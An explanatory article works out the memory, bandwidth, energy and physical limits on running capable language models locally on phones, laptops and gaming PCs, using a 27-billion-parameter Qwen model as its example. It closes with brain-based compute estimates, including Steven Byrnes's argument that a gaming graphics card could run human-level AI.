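# Energy and hardware limits on running highly capable, fast AI models on commodity computers

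## What a computer must do to run a language model

Inference means getting output from a trained AI model, and local inference means doing this on the user's own computer. Most people use language models through services such as ChatGPT or Claude, which run the models in a company's data centre. But some developers let anyone download their models' parameters, the learned numbers that make up a model, and free programs can run these open-weight models on a home computer. A Windows Central reviewer took about five minutes to get one answering questions on a Lenovo laptop.

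The model was Qwen3.8 27B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. It has 27 billion parameters and takes up about 17 GB at roughly four bits per parameter. It will be the example from here on. The same reviewer warned that it is too heavy for the average PC. A commodity computer here means a phone, laptop or desktop sold to ordinary buyers, including a gaming PC with one graphics card, but not a server. Whether the model has to be too heavy for the average PC, and whether a much better one could run quickly and cheaply on a commodity computer, depends first on what the machine has to do for each word.

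### From prompt to answer

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model takes the tokens so far and calculates a probability for every token that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, describes this loop and says that nobody runs it in this form, because each step would process the entire text from the beginning.

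Attention is the part of the model through which each token draws on earlier ones. For every token, an attention layer calculates two lists of numbers, a key and a value. When the model processes a later token, it uses the keys to find which earlier tokens are relevant and draws information from their values. Since a token's keys and values never change, the program can store them in the KV cache instead of recalculating them. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) likens this cache to a private notebook that gains an entry with every token. The model reads the whole cache each time it generates a token.

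Inference with the cache has two stages. In prefill, the model processes all the prompt's tokens together and fills the cache. In decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, with a full pass through the model for each, because every new token depends on the last. The user waits through prefill before seeing the first word, and decode speed determines how fast the words then appear.

### Memory

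The model has to fit before anything else matters:

Memory needed = parameters × bytes per parameter + KV cache

At 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter, 27 billion parameters take 54 GB. Quantization stores each parameter with fewer bits, and at exactly four bits the same model would take 13.5 GB. Real four-bit files are larger because they also store scaling factors and usually keep some parts of the model at higher precision. Engadget's *What hardware does your PC need to run a local AI model?* lists 17 GB for Google's Gemma 3 27B, or about five bits per parameter, and 43 GB for Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. It also reports that Kimi K3, an open-weight model that ranked near the frontier in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and that its weights alone take roughly 1.4 TB.

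The cache has a formula of its own:

KV cache = 2 × attention layers × KV heads × numbers per head × bytes per number × tokens

The 2 stands for the key and the value, and a KV head is one of several sets of keys and values that a layer stores. Qwen, Alibaba's model team, lists 64 layers for the 27B model, of which only 16 use full attention, with 4 KV heads of 256 numbers each. At two bytes per number, that makes about 66 kB per token. A conversation of 8,000 tokens then needs half a gigabyte, which is little compared with the size of the model. The longest text the model accepts without special settings, 262,144 tokens, needs about 17 GB, as much as the model.

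Only 16 of the model's 64 layers keep such a cache. If all of them did, it would take four times as much memory. The other 48 use a design called Gated DeltaNet, which holds a state of fixed size regardless of the text's length, according to *Qwen3.6 27B W4A16*, 88plug's page for a compressed version of the model. Older models lacked this saving. *How To Scale Your Model* calculates that LLaMA 2-13B, a model half the size of the example, needs a 6.7 GB cache for only 8,192 tokens. Storing the example model's cache at one byte per number halves its size, so a graphics card with 24 GB has room for between 100,000 and 200,000 tokens after loading 17 GB of weights, less whatever memory the software needs.

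### Arithmetic

FLOP per token ≈ 2 × active parameters

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. For each parameter, the processor does two: it multiplies the parameter by a number and adds the product to a running sum. The example model uses all 27 billion of its parameters for every token, so each token takes 54 billion FLOP. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, but all of them must still be in memory.

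A graphics card can do that much arithmetic quickly. Nvidia's top gaming card, the RTX 5090, peaks at 104.8 trillion FLOP per second in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Blackwell architecture deep dive*. Its specialised matrix units reach 209.5 trillion on 16-bit numbers, according to HMC Tech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Full Specs*. At those rates, the arithmetic for one token takes a quarter to half a millisecond.

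Prefill requires a lot of arithmetic. A prompt of 8,000 tokens takes some 430 trillion FLOP, or about two seconds on the RTX 5090's matrix units at their 16-bit peak, and attention over a long text adds more. An ordinary desktop processor manages around one trillion FLOP per second, so the same prompt would take seven minutes. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) timed a smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, on tasks with 8,000 tokens of context. The first token came after 0.45 seconds on the RTX 5090 and after 9.7 seconds on the RTX 5060 Ti, a cheaper card of the same generation. The two cards differed only by a factor of 3.5 to 4.6 in tokens per second, so arithmetic alone probably does not explain the longer wait.

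### Memory bandwidth

Decode runs into a different limit:

Highest decode speed = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that the processor can read from memory. To write one token, the processor must use every active parameter. *Silicon Showdown* (Javat and Kazakov, 2026) lists 96 MB of fast on-chip storage for the RTX 5090, which is too little to hold 17 GB of weights. The processor must therefore read the full 17 GB from memory for each token.

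The card reads 1,792 GB per second. Reading the 17 GB needed for each token takes 9.5 milliseconds, which limits the card to about 105 tokens per second. A laptop that reads 150 GB per second needs 113 milliseconds, which limits it to about 9 tokens per second. Faster arithmetic would not raise either limit. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) applies the same calculation to a phone that reads 77 GB per second and runs an 8-billion-parameter model stored in 4 GB. The result is 19 tokens per second, which is within the range the paper reports for current flagship phones.

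The RTX 5090 spends at most half a millisecond on arithmetic and 9.5 milliseconds on reading memory, so its arithmetic units are idle for about 95% of the time or more. Ordinary processors have the same imbalance to a lesser degree. According to *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026), a typical one can perform about a trillion floating-point operations per second and read 50 GB per second from memory, so it would need to do 20 operations for every byte it reads to stay busy. A four-bit parameter takes up half a byte and requires two operations, so the model needs only four operations per byte.

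Data centres get around this by batching, that is, by serving many requests with each reading of the weights. How To Scale Your Model calculates that one of Google's chips needs about 240 requests in progress at once before arithmetic, and no longer memory, limits the main matrix calculations. Somebody alone at a laptop usually has one request. The machine reads the whole model for a single token, and then does it again. (Even a data centre cannot share the reading of the KV cache, since every conversation has its own.)

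The computer must also read the cache for each token, so decode slows as the text grows. When the example model's context is full and the cache uses one byte per number, the computer reads about 26 GB per token, and the RTX 5090's ceiling falls from 105 to about 70 tokens per second.

These speeds are upper limits, and how far real programs fall short of them varies widely. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) measured single-user decode on models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and found that the L4, a modest data-centre card, reached about 81% of its peak bandwidth, while the much faster H100 reached 27%. The paper attributes the H100's shortfall to the time the main processor takes to launch each small step of the calculation. Such delays matter more when memory is faster, so the estimate of 105 tokens per second is less reliable than the estimate of 9. *Capacity over TFLOPS* (2026)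 ran a four-bit 27B model on processors without a usable graphics card and got 2.36 tokens per second on a 2022 desktop processor and 0.62 on a 2018 laptop processor. If each token required reading 17 GB, the desktop was reading about 40 GB per second, close to the expected 50. The laptop was reading only about 10, so something besides memory may have limited its speed.

One legitimate way around the bandwidth limit on speed is speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in a single pass. Microsoft uses it in a small model built into Windows, according to Shivam's *Perplexity may have a way to run LLMs on consumer hardware*. When the guesses are right, reading the weights once yields several tokens. Bandwidth therefore limits passes through the model per second, which is the same as tokens per second only when no such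 technique is used.

A model that doesn't fit in the graphics card's memory loses far more speed than any of these refinements can recover. The RTX 5080 has 16 GB of memory, which it reads at 960 GB per second. If the 17 GB model fitted, the ceiling would be 56 tokens per second. With 14 GB on the card and 3 GB in the PC's main memory, which supplies about 50 GB per second, each token takes 15 milliseconds for the card's share and 60 for the rest, so the ceiling drops to about 13 tokens per second. Javat and Kazakov measured a speed loss of more than 90% with 70-billion-parameter models, which don't fit even on the 5090. *Local Inference of LLMs on Long Contexts (2026)* also names memory capacity as the main limitation for a single user.

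### The computers people can buy

The table applies the bandwidth formula to current machines. The phone figures come from Patel and Singh, who put the practical limit on phones at models of about 4 billion parameters. For the laptops, Business Today's *M6 vs M5 MacBook Pro* (2026) gives the memory and bandwidth of Apple's 14-inch model, and Tom's Hardware (2026) gives those of the larger M5 Pro. The graphics cards' memory and power figures come from PC Gamer's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5090*. Their bandwidth figures come from Javat and Kazakov, except the RTX 5070's, which comes from The FPS Review.

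| Class | Memory for the model | Bandwidth | Power | Ceiling for the 17 GB model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship phone | 8 GB, shared | 77 GB/s | about 10 W | does not fit |
| 16 GB laptop (MacBook Pro M6) | 16 GB, shared | 153 GB/s | up to about 70 W | does not fit |
| Same laptop, more memory | 24 or 32 GB, shared | 170 GB/s | up to about 70 W | 10 tokens/s |
| Large-memory laptop (M5 Pro) | up to 64 GB, shared | 307 GB/s | roughly 100 W | 18 tokens/s |
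| Gaming desktop, RTX 5070 | 12 GB on the card | 672 GB/s | 250 W, card only | does not fit |
| Gaming desktop, RTX 5080 | 16 GB on the card | 960 GB/s | 360 W, card only | does not fit |
| Gaming desktop, RTX 5090 | 32 GB on the card | 1,792 GB/s | 575 W, card only | 105 tokens/s |

"Shared" means that the operating system and every open program use the same memory as the model. The laptop power figures are rough. The 70 W is the rating of the adapter that came with the M5 version of the 14-inch machine, according to the news post *apple announces macbook pro with m5 chip* (2025), and the 100 W is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. For the RTX 5090, Nvidia's *GeForce RTX 5090* specifies a 1,000 W power supply for the PC.

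Graphics cards have faster memory than laptops with shared memory, but less of it. A few machines have memory that is both large and fast. Tom's Hardware's *Apple launches new M6 and M5 Ultra Apple silicon chips* reports that Apple's M5 Ultra desktop goes up to 512 GB at 1.2 TB per second. It starts at $5,499, however, and TechSpot puts the price of a fully equipped one above $15,000. Shops sell it to ordinary buyers, so it barely qualifies as a commodity computer.

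The computers people already own are much more modest. IT之家's *Steam 2026 年 11 月软硬件调查报告发布* (2026) gives the November results of a survey of users of Steam, the PC games store. The most common amount of graphics memory was 8 GB, which 35% of users had. Another 21% had 12 GB and 17% had 16 GB, so the example model would not fit on the graphics card of at least 73% of them. In main memory, 41% had 16 GB and 37% had 32 GB. The survey is voluntary, and its results swing from month to month. Windows Central's *Windows 10 is losing Steam gamers* (2026) attributes a September jump in 32 GB machines, which disappeared by October, to a change in who answered. Gamers probably own better hardware than most people, so if anything these numbers overstate what the typical computer has.

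### What "highly capable", "fast" and "cheap" mean

All three words need a measure, since almost any machine can run *some* language model at *some* speed.

"Highly capable" here means a few months behind the frontier, which is the most capable models publicly available at a given date. The lag is the time since a frontier model first reached the same score on broad tests. We use a lag because a fixed score would be out of date within a year. Engadget cites April 2026 rankings by the testing firm Artificial Analysis in which Qwen3.5 27B, an earlier model of the example's size, scored 42, level with OpenAI's GPT-5 at its medium setting. The leading models scored 57. GPT-5 had come out the previous August, so the smaller model was at least eight months behind. The tests have to be broad because the result can depend heavily on which test is chosen. In Qwen's own comparison, Qwen3.8 27B beats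 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 by 61.7 to 53.4 on the programming test SWE-bench Pro, but loses by 30.8 to 40.0 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard academic questions.

"Fast" has two measures. For conversation it is tokens per second, and Engadget's rule of thumb is that anything above five to ten keeps pace with most readers. By that standard a 150 GB/s laptop with enough memory is just about adequate. But current models reason at length before they answer, and the user may not care to read any of that. What counts then is the time to finish the task:

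Time to finish = prompt tokens ÷ prefill speed + output tokens ÷ decode speed

Generating ten thousand tokens of reasoning and answer takes a minute and a half on the graphics card, at 105 tokens per second, and over 18 minutes on the laptop, at 9. For demanding work, Qwen recommends allowing up to 262,144 tokens of reasoning, which would take about 40 minutes on the graphics card and eight hours on the laptop. Telling the model to think less does not reliably save time, since Qwen warns that on multi-step tasks it can lead to failures and retries that take longer overall.

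"Cheap" here means low in purchase price plus running cost, which is mostly electricity, compared with what a cloud service charges for similar work. Apple's smallest desktop with the M6 chip starts at $899, and upgrading to 32 GB of memory, enough for the example model, costs another $400. The $1,299 total equals about five and a half years of a $20-a-month subscription. For someone who needed a new computer anyway, the added expense is only the $400 upgrade. Someone who already owns a suitable machine pays only for electricity.

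## What physics says about the least energy needed

All the electricity a computer uses ends up as heat. Energy per token therefore affects how fast a phone or thin laptop can generate text without overheating, and it also affects the electricity bill. Engineers can reduce most of this energy use, but ordinary digital logic must use a minimum amount of energy because it erases information.

### The Landauer limit

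The physicist Rolf Landauer proposed this minimum in 1961. Consider a memory cell that holds a 0 or a 1 with equal probability. Its entropy, a measure of how many states it could be in, is k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin). To erase the cell, the computer sets it to 0 whatever it held before. Only one state is then possible, so the cell's entropy is zero. By the second law of thermodynamics total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least the k ln 2 that the cell lost. They gain it by absorbing heat, and at temperature T that takes T times as many joules:

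Least heat per erased bit = k × T × ln 2

At 300 kelvin, the temperature of a warm room, the limit is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Cooling the chip hardly helps. Demaine, Lynch and colleagues (2016) calculate in *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* that even liquid nitrogen would lower the limit by less than a factor of five.

Processors constantly erase bits. An AND gate takes two bits and outputs a 1 only if both are 1. An output of 0 could have come from any of three input pairs, so the gate has lost information, and Demaine and colleagues count each use as one erased bit.

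A transistor working at the Landauer limit would make too many errors to be useful, though. The probability that random thermal motion pushes a bit over an energy barrier E is roughly e^(−E/kT), which is one half for a barrier of kT ln 2. A barrier of 40 kT lowers this to 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. A large chip may have 80 billion transistors and switch a tenth of them 1.8 billion times a second, so even at 40 kT it would make about 60 errors every second. At 100 kT it would probably make none in the age of the universe.

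In *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems*, Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues (2026) take 100 kT, or 0.4 attojoules (1 aJ = 10⁻¹⁸ joules), as the practical minimum energy for logic that must never fail. Their simulations of one of today's best transistors give 30 to 50 aJ per switch, about a hundred times that minimum. Neural networks tolerate occasional errors, so hardware built for them could use somewhat less than the minimum.

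### From one switch to one calculation

An arithmetic operation takes many switches, and the signals also have to travel along wires. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates how many operations per joule a chip could achieve once engineers had optimised both the switches and the wires. CMOS is the transistor technology in almost all present processors. The estimate is for four-bit operations, because short numbers need the least energy and neural networks can often work with them.

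The first cost is the transistors:

Transistor energy per operation = energy per switch × switches per operation

Ho and colleagues estimate the energy per switch at 0.03 to 1 aJ by starting from the Landauer limit and adding one to two orders of magnitude for reliability. (They give the limit as 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which is kT without the ln 2, but the difference is negligible for so wide a range.) At the low end, about 7 kT, roughly one switch in 1,400 would fail, so it suits only a chip that tolerates or corrects many errors.

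They estimate the number of switches by counting the parts of a four-bit multiplier. Its 16 AND gates, 8 full adders and 4 half adders need 368 transistors, which they round down to 300 to allow for better design. Typically about 10% of a chip's transistors switch in each clock cycle, so the minimum is 30 switches. The maximum is 3,000, which allows for ten times as many transistors to control the calculation and assumes that all of them switch. Nvidia's H100, the leading data-centre chip of 2023, supports that factor of ten. It has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it completes in a clock cycle. If a third of them are used for these operations, that is still ten times what a bare 16-bit multiplier would need.

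The second cost is the wires. A wire stores charge, and an ordinary chip turns the energy of that charge into heat each time the signal changes:

Wire energy per operation = capacitance per metre × average wire length × number of wires × voltage²

| Quantity | Present chips | Range assumed at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Capacitance per metre | 200 pF | 20 to 200 pF |
| Average wire length | about 240 nm | 12.5 to 190 nm |
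| Supply voltage | about 0.7 V | 0.1 to 0.6 V |
| Wires charged per operation | no estimate | 30 to 3,000 |

Capacitance has barely changed in 15 years, so the low end of its range assumes an improvement that the recent trend doesn't support. Voltage matters most because switching energy is proportional to its square. In theory a transistor can still switch at 0.036 V, but Ho and colleagues doubt that complex logic would work at that voltage, so they use 0.1 V as their lower limit.

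Leakage, the current that flows through a transistor even when it is off, matters little. If the H100's 80 billion transistors were of an older type, they would lose about 520 watts to leakage. Ho and colleagues calculate that with FinFETs, which have a raised channel that shuts off much better, the loss is about a hundredth of a watt. Ignoring leakage is least safe at the lowest voltages in the table, because a chip runs slowly at low voltage and so leaks for longer during each operation.

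With every value at the middle of its range, the transistors use about 52 aJ per operation and the wires about 55 aJ, which would allow 9 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. Ho and colleagues instead drew random values from all the ranges many times and got an average of 4.7 × 10¹⁵, or about 210 aJ per operation. Their figure is lower mainly because the ranges are so wide that the energy used by either the transistors or the wires is often far above its middle value and makes up most of the total.

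The estimate has a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five either way. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses this estimate. Its range of two standard deviations either side runs from 1.6 × 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations per joule, a factor of about 600. All of this spread comes from judgements about what future engineers can do, and Ho and colleagues call their paper a first attempt.

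### How much closer chips have come

The H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule. Ho and colleagues compare this with their limit by assuming that the energy of a multiplication grows with the square of the number of bits. A 16-bit operation then takes 16 times as much energy as a four-bit one, and the limit becomes 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule, 207 times the H100's efficiency.

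Nvidia's newest data-centre chip, Rubin, has closed little of that gap. Nvidia specifies 4 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second and 35 × 10¹⁵ four-bit ones. Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026) report in *Vera Rubin* that the chip has two power settings, 1,800 and 2,300 watts. At 16 bits, it therefore performs 1.7 to 2.2 × 10¹² operations per joule, at most 1.6 times the H100's figure, which leaves a 130- to 170-fold gap. At four bits, it performs 1.5 to 1.9 × 10¹³ operations per joule, which leaves a 240- to 310-fold gap. The higher efficiency figure in each range is generous because it assumes the chip runs at full speed at the lower power setting.

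Such slow progress at 16 bits is unusual. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that efficiency had doubled about every two years, a pace that would multiply it by 2.7 in three years. According to Chu and colleagues, Nvidia doubled the width of Rubin's matrix units only for four-bit and eight-bit numbers. Much of the recent gain has therefore come from using shorter numbers, and their length can be halved only twice more, from four bits to one.

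If efficiency did keep growing by 40% a year, chips would need about 16 years from 2023 to reach the limit. GATE's range turns that into anything from 6 to 25 years. Home hardware has further to go. The RTX 5090 graphics card manages 1.68 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per second at 575 watts, according to HMC Tech, which is 2.9 × 10¹² per joule and a factor of 1,600 below the limit. (The 3,352 trillion operations per second that Nvidia advertises for the card is twice as high because it counts operations the card can skip when half the numbers are zero.)

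Some researchers think CMOS is much closer to its energy limit. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the floor at around 100 femtojoules (fJ) per operation, where 1 fJ is 1,000 aJ. It cites Ho and colleagues among its sources, but their figure is about 0.2 fJ. The 100 fJ floor cannot be right for four-bit operations, because Rubin already uses only about 50 to 66 fJ for each one.

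### The energy for one token

Ho and colleagues also list how much energy different steps use in present hardware. Reading one bit from DRAM, the chips that make up a computer's main memory, takes about 5 picojoules (pJ), or 5,000 fJ. A 16-bit operation takes about 150 fJ. For each token, the example model reads 17 GB and performs 54 billion operations. Its parameters are four-bit, but programs often unpack them to 16 bits before multiplying.

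| Part of the work | Calculation | Energy per token |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the parameters | 136 billion bits × 5 pJ | 0.68 J |
| Arithmetic today | 54 billion operations × 150 fJ | 8 mJ |
| Arithmetic at the estimated CMOS limit | 54 billion ÷ 4.7 × 10¹⁵ per joule | 12 µJ |
| Arithmetic at the Landauer limit | 54 billion × 16 bits × kT ln 2 | 2.5 nJ |

Reading a parameter takes 25 pJ, over 80 times the 0.3 pJ needed to calculate with it. If arithmetic took no energy, the energy per token would fall by about 1%.

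The 150 fJ covers only the operation itself, so the comparison may understate the energy arithmetic uses. Attributing all the power an H100 draws at its peak 16-bit rate to arithmetic gives 38 millijoules per token. The same method gives about 150 millijoules on an RTX 5090. Memory still uses over four times as much energy as arithmetic.

Distance explains much of the difference. By the wire formula, charging 5 cm of wire at 0.7 V takes 4.9 pJ, about the energy needed to read a bit from memory. Charging a typical 240 nm wire between transistors takes 24 aJ, about 200,000 times less. The Landauer limit does not apply to moving a bit, since nothing is erased, so the energy needed depends on engineering, specifically how far the bit travels and at what voltage. Ho and colleagues put the energy needed to send a bit across a chip at 600 fJ. If all 17 GB could be stored on the processor itself,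 reading it at 600 fJ per bit would take about 0.08 J, an eighth of the energy it takes now but still ten times the energy used for the arithmetic.

At the table's present-day energy figures, a device that can draw 10 watts, about what a flagship phone uses, could process 14 or 15 tokens per second. At the estimated CMOS limit, 10 watts would be enough for the arithmetic of more than 800,000 tokens per second. The limit on arithmetic is therefore not what constrains a local machine, and this would hold even if the estimate were wrong by a factor of a hundred.

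Reading the parameters takes more energy than the arithmetic only when the model generates text for one user. In prefill, the arithmetic for an 8,000-token prompt takes about 65 joules, while reading the parameters once takes 0.68 joules. With batching, if 240 users share each reading, each user's share is 3 millijoules, less than the energy used for that user's arithmetic.

These figures also cover only part of the power a whole computer draws. At 105 tokens per second, the RTX 5090's theoretical maximum, reading the parameters would take 72 watts. The card is rated at 575 watts, so at that speed it could use up to 5.5 joules per token. The remaining power would go to things the table omits, such as control circuits, on-chip memory and losses in power delivery.

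### What the limit leaves out

Ho and colleagues' estimate applies to digital chips that erase information as they work and keep memory separate from the processor. Other designs could use less energy.

Reversible computing avoids the Landauer limit by not erasing anything. It uses gates whose inputs can be worked out from their outputs. A Toffoli gate, for instance, passes two bits through unchanged and flips a third only if both are 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it becomes the AND of the other two. A program built this way accumulates intermediate results, which it must store and later clear by running the calculation backwards. Demaine and colleagues note that general methods for making any program reversible can square the memory it needs or make its running time exponential. Particular algorithms can do much better, but any extra memory use is a problem on computers that barely have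 room for the model.

The circuits must also change voltage gradually to recover the energy in their wires, which makes them slow. Quanta Magazine (2025) explains that they might still suit AI, because a reversible chip gives off less heat the more slowly it runs, and AI calculations divide easily among many chips. If heat per operation falls in proportion to speed, ten chips at a tenth of the speed do the same work with a tenth of the energy. But this requires buying ten chips instead of one, and leakage limits how much energy slowing down can save.

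FirstPrinciples cites theoretical estimates that reversible chips could be up to 4,000 times as efficient as ordinary ones. The gains achieved so far are far smaller. In August 2025, the London company Vaire Computing tested a chip called Ice River that used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same calculation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Vaire hopes to have a commercially competitive chip by 2027 or 2028. Ordinary PCs were already using a related idea in 2012, when AMD processors recycled energy in their clock circuits and cut overall consumption by 24%, according to Demaine and colleagues. For the example model, reversible arithmetic alone would save about 1%. Recovering energy from the wires that lead to memory would save more.

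Analog computing, which represents numbers with physical quantities such as voltages, avoids the limit for another reason. Tkachenko (2025) argues in *Thermodynamic cost of inference and learning in physical neural networks* that Landauer's cost comes from memory that can rest in either of two states. A physical network that settles into a single state for each input has no such memory to erase, and its calculations need no energy if it runs slowly enough. At the fastest useful speed, Tkachenko estimates that a model with 65 billion parameters would need 10⁻¹⁴ joules per token. Digital hardware would need 10⁻⁸ joules at the Landauer limit, and present hardware needs about 1 joule.

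This bound assumes an ideal material. It leaves out the energy needed to convert signals, control the machine and store the parameters, which Tkachenko says dominates the energy use of real devices. The theory also does not yet cover attention, and the supporting simulations used a network with 1,510 parameters that recognised handwritten digits. The result shows that thermodynamics permits enormous energy savings, but it gives very little evidence about whether anyone can build the machine.

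Better algorithms need no new physics. The limit concerns operations per joule, and what a user wants is finished tasks:

Tasks per joule = operations per joule ÷ operations per task

Neither Landauer's argument nor Ho and colleagues' estimate covers how many operations a task requires. A newer 27-billion-parameter model with the same design and file size uses the same energy per token as an older one, even if its answers are much better. A mixture-of-experts model of the same total size that activated only 3 billion parameters for each token would read about 1.9 GB per token and use 0.08 joules instead of 0.68. At 16 bits, the example model would take up 54 GB and need 2.2 joules per token for reading, so quantization has already cut its reading energy by more than two-thirds.

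Software can also increase the energy used per answer. At the table's energy per token, the example model uses about 700 joules for a 1,000-token answer. If it used Qwen's full reasoning allowance of 262,144 tokens, it would need at least 180,000 joules for one problem. Whether that raises or lowers capability per joule depends on whether the short answer would have been right.

This is why *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) recommends comparing the efficiency of AI systems only on a fixed benchmark and with an explicit statement of which energy uses are counted. It treats limits on the Landauer scale as reference points far from what real systems achieve. It cites the human brain, which uses about 20 watts, as evidence that general intelligence can run on little power.

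## Estimates drawn from the human brain

The human brain uses 20 watts, less than many laptops under load. The computation it does on that power is enough for human-level ability, so an estimate of that computation could be compared with what a graphics card can do. This approach doesn't require a theory of intelligence, but it relies on neuroscience that is much less certain than the arithmetic.

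### Counting synaptic signals

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways of making the estimate. The main one starts from how brain cells signal. A neuron sends out brief electrical pulses called spikes. Each spike travels to the neuron's synapses, its junctions with other neurons, and at each synapse it raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount known as the synaptic weight. Synaptic weights play roughly the role that parameters play in a language model. The estimate is then:

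FLOP per second = synapses × spikes per synapse per second × FLOP per spike

| Quantity | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Spikes per synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 |
| FLOP per spike | 1 | 100 |
| FLOP per second | 10¹³ | 10¹⁷ |

Several older estimates assumed 10 to 100 spikes per second. Carlsmith thinks the brain does not have enough energy for that, and cites a calculation that an average of only 1.8 spikes per second would take more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. The low figure of one FLOP per spike counts only the addition of the weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. The high figure of 100 allows for complications such as the way each signal rises and fades, which one researcher estimated at 40 FLOP.

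A model of the brain must also compute when each neuron fires. The brain has only about 100 billion neurons, but a program may have to update each one a thousand or more times a second. Simple neuron models need 5,000 to 13,000 FLOP per second per neuron, which adds about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, a classic description of a neuron's electrical behaviour, needs about a million per neuron, or 10¹⁷ in total. Some artificial networks trained to imitate single neurons need up to 10¹⁰ per neuron, or up to 10²¹ in total. Carlsmith treats these last figures as weak evidence, because such networks may use far more computation than the neuron's job requires.

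The other three methods serve mostly as checks. One takes a part of the brain whose function engineers can already imitate and scales up to the whole brain. Hans Moravec did this in 1988 with the retina and got 10¹⁴ calculations per second. Another divides the brain's power, 20 watts, by the Landauer limit, which gives a maximum of about 7 × 10²¹ bit erasures per second. The last compares the amount of communication in brains and computers and gives 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, though Carlsmith did not vet this estimate.

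Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and that there is a less than 10% chance that the task requires more than 10²¹. The RTX 5090 graphics card peaks at 2 × 10¹⁴ with 16-bit numbers and 1.7 × 10¹⁵ with four-bit ones, so its arithmetic speed is already in the middle of the range. At the card's limit of 105 tokens per second, the example model uses only about 6 × 10¹² FLOP per second, which is below the range.

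That comparison is less encouraging than it looks, because Carlsmith assumes that the computer has all the memory and bandwidth it needs. He says the estimates therefore cannot show which actual computers could match a person. When Eugene Izhikevich ran a large brain simulation, he could not store the synaptic weights, which would have taken 10,000 terabytes, so he had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every step.

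Neuroscientists also may not know which details matter. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and a map of their connections has been available since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations. That is reason for considerable doubt about an estimate for 100 billion neurons.

Even a correct estimate of the brain's computation would not be the minimum needed to match its abilities. Carlsmith compares making such an estimate to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many are enough, though a better design might need far fewer. The saving can be large for a single task. A program with under 50 million parameters plays chess far better than any human, while even a honeybee has about a billion synapses.

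### The case that a gaming card is enough

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes uses the brain estimate in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) to judge what a gaming PC could run. He gives a 75% probability that a PC with an RTX 4090, the top gaming card of the time, could run an artificial general intelligence (AGI) at human speed. By AGI he means a system as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann. He gives an 85% probability that a high-end gaming PC of 2033 could run one at a fifth of human speed or better. Both figures assume that somebody has already discovered how to build such a system and that researchers have then had about three years to make it efficient.

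He starts with Carlsmith's formula and takes the lower figures: 10¹⁴ synapses, a firing rate nearer 0.1 than 1 spike per second, and one FLOP per spike. That gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. He then argues that the true requirement is lower still, perhaps by a factor of 100, because a programmer who understood the brain's methods could implement them directly on a chip without simulating neurons. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers in a few clock cycles, but would take vastly longer to simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication.

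In December 2025 Byrnes added an example from video games. The Super Nintendo of 1990 ran at about 3 megahertz. A perfectly faithful emulator struggled on a 3-gigahertz PC in 2011, yet emulators good enough for playing games had run on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s. The principle is convincing, but the factor of 100 is a guess for which he says he offers no justification. His conclusion does not depend on it, because even without that reduction his upper figure of 10¹⁴ FLOP per second is close to the RTX 4090's 8.3 × 10¹³.

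Byrnes makes a bolder estimate for memory, that an adult brain holds at most about 100 billion bits of learned information, or roughly 10 GB. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would compress to about 100 GB, and he guesses that it holds 100 times as much of the same kind of knowledge as any person does. That implies 1 GB for the tenth or so of the cortex that stores such knowledge, and 10 GB for the whole cortex. As a check, storing 100 bits every second for 25 years would also come to 10 GB.

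With 10¹⁴ synapses, this works out at a thousandth of a bit per synapse, which sounds absurdly low. Byrnes's explanation is that synapses calculate as well as store information. If the brain uses one fact in a thousand calculations, it may need a thousand synapses for it, whereas a computer can store the fact once and read it for each calculation. For example, the visual cortex probably has to learn edge detection separately for each small patch of the visual field.

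The RTX 4090 can read about 1,000 GB per second, so it could go through 10 GB of knowledge 100 times a second. Byrnes thinks this is very likely enough for thinking at human speed, especially since people seem to use only a small part of their memory at any moment.

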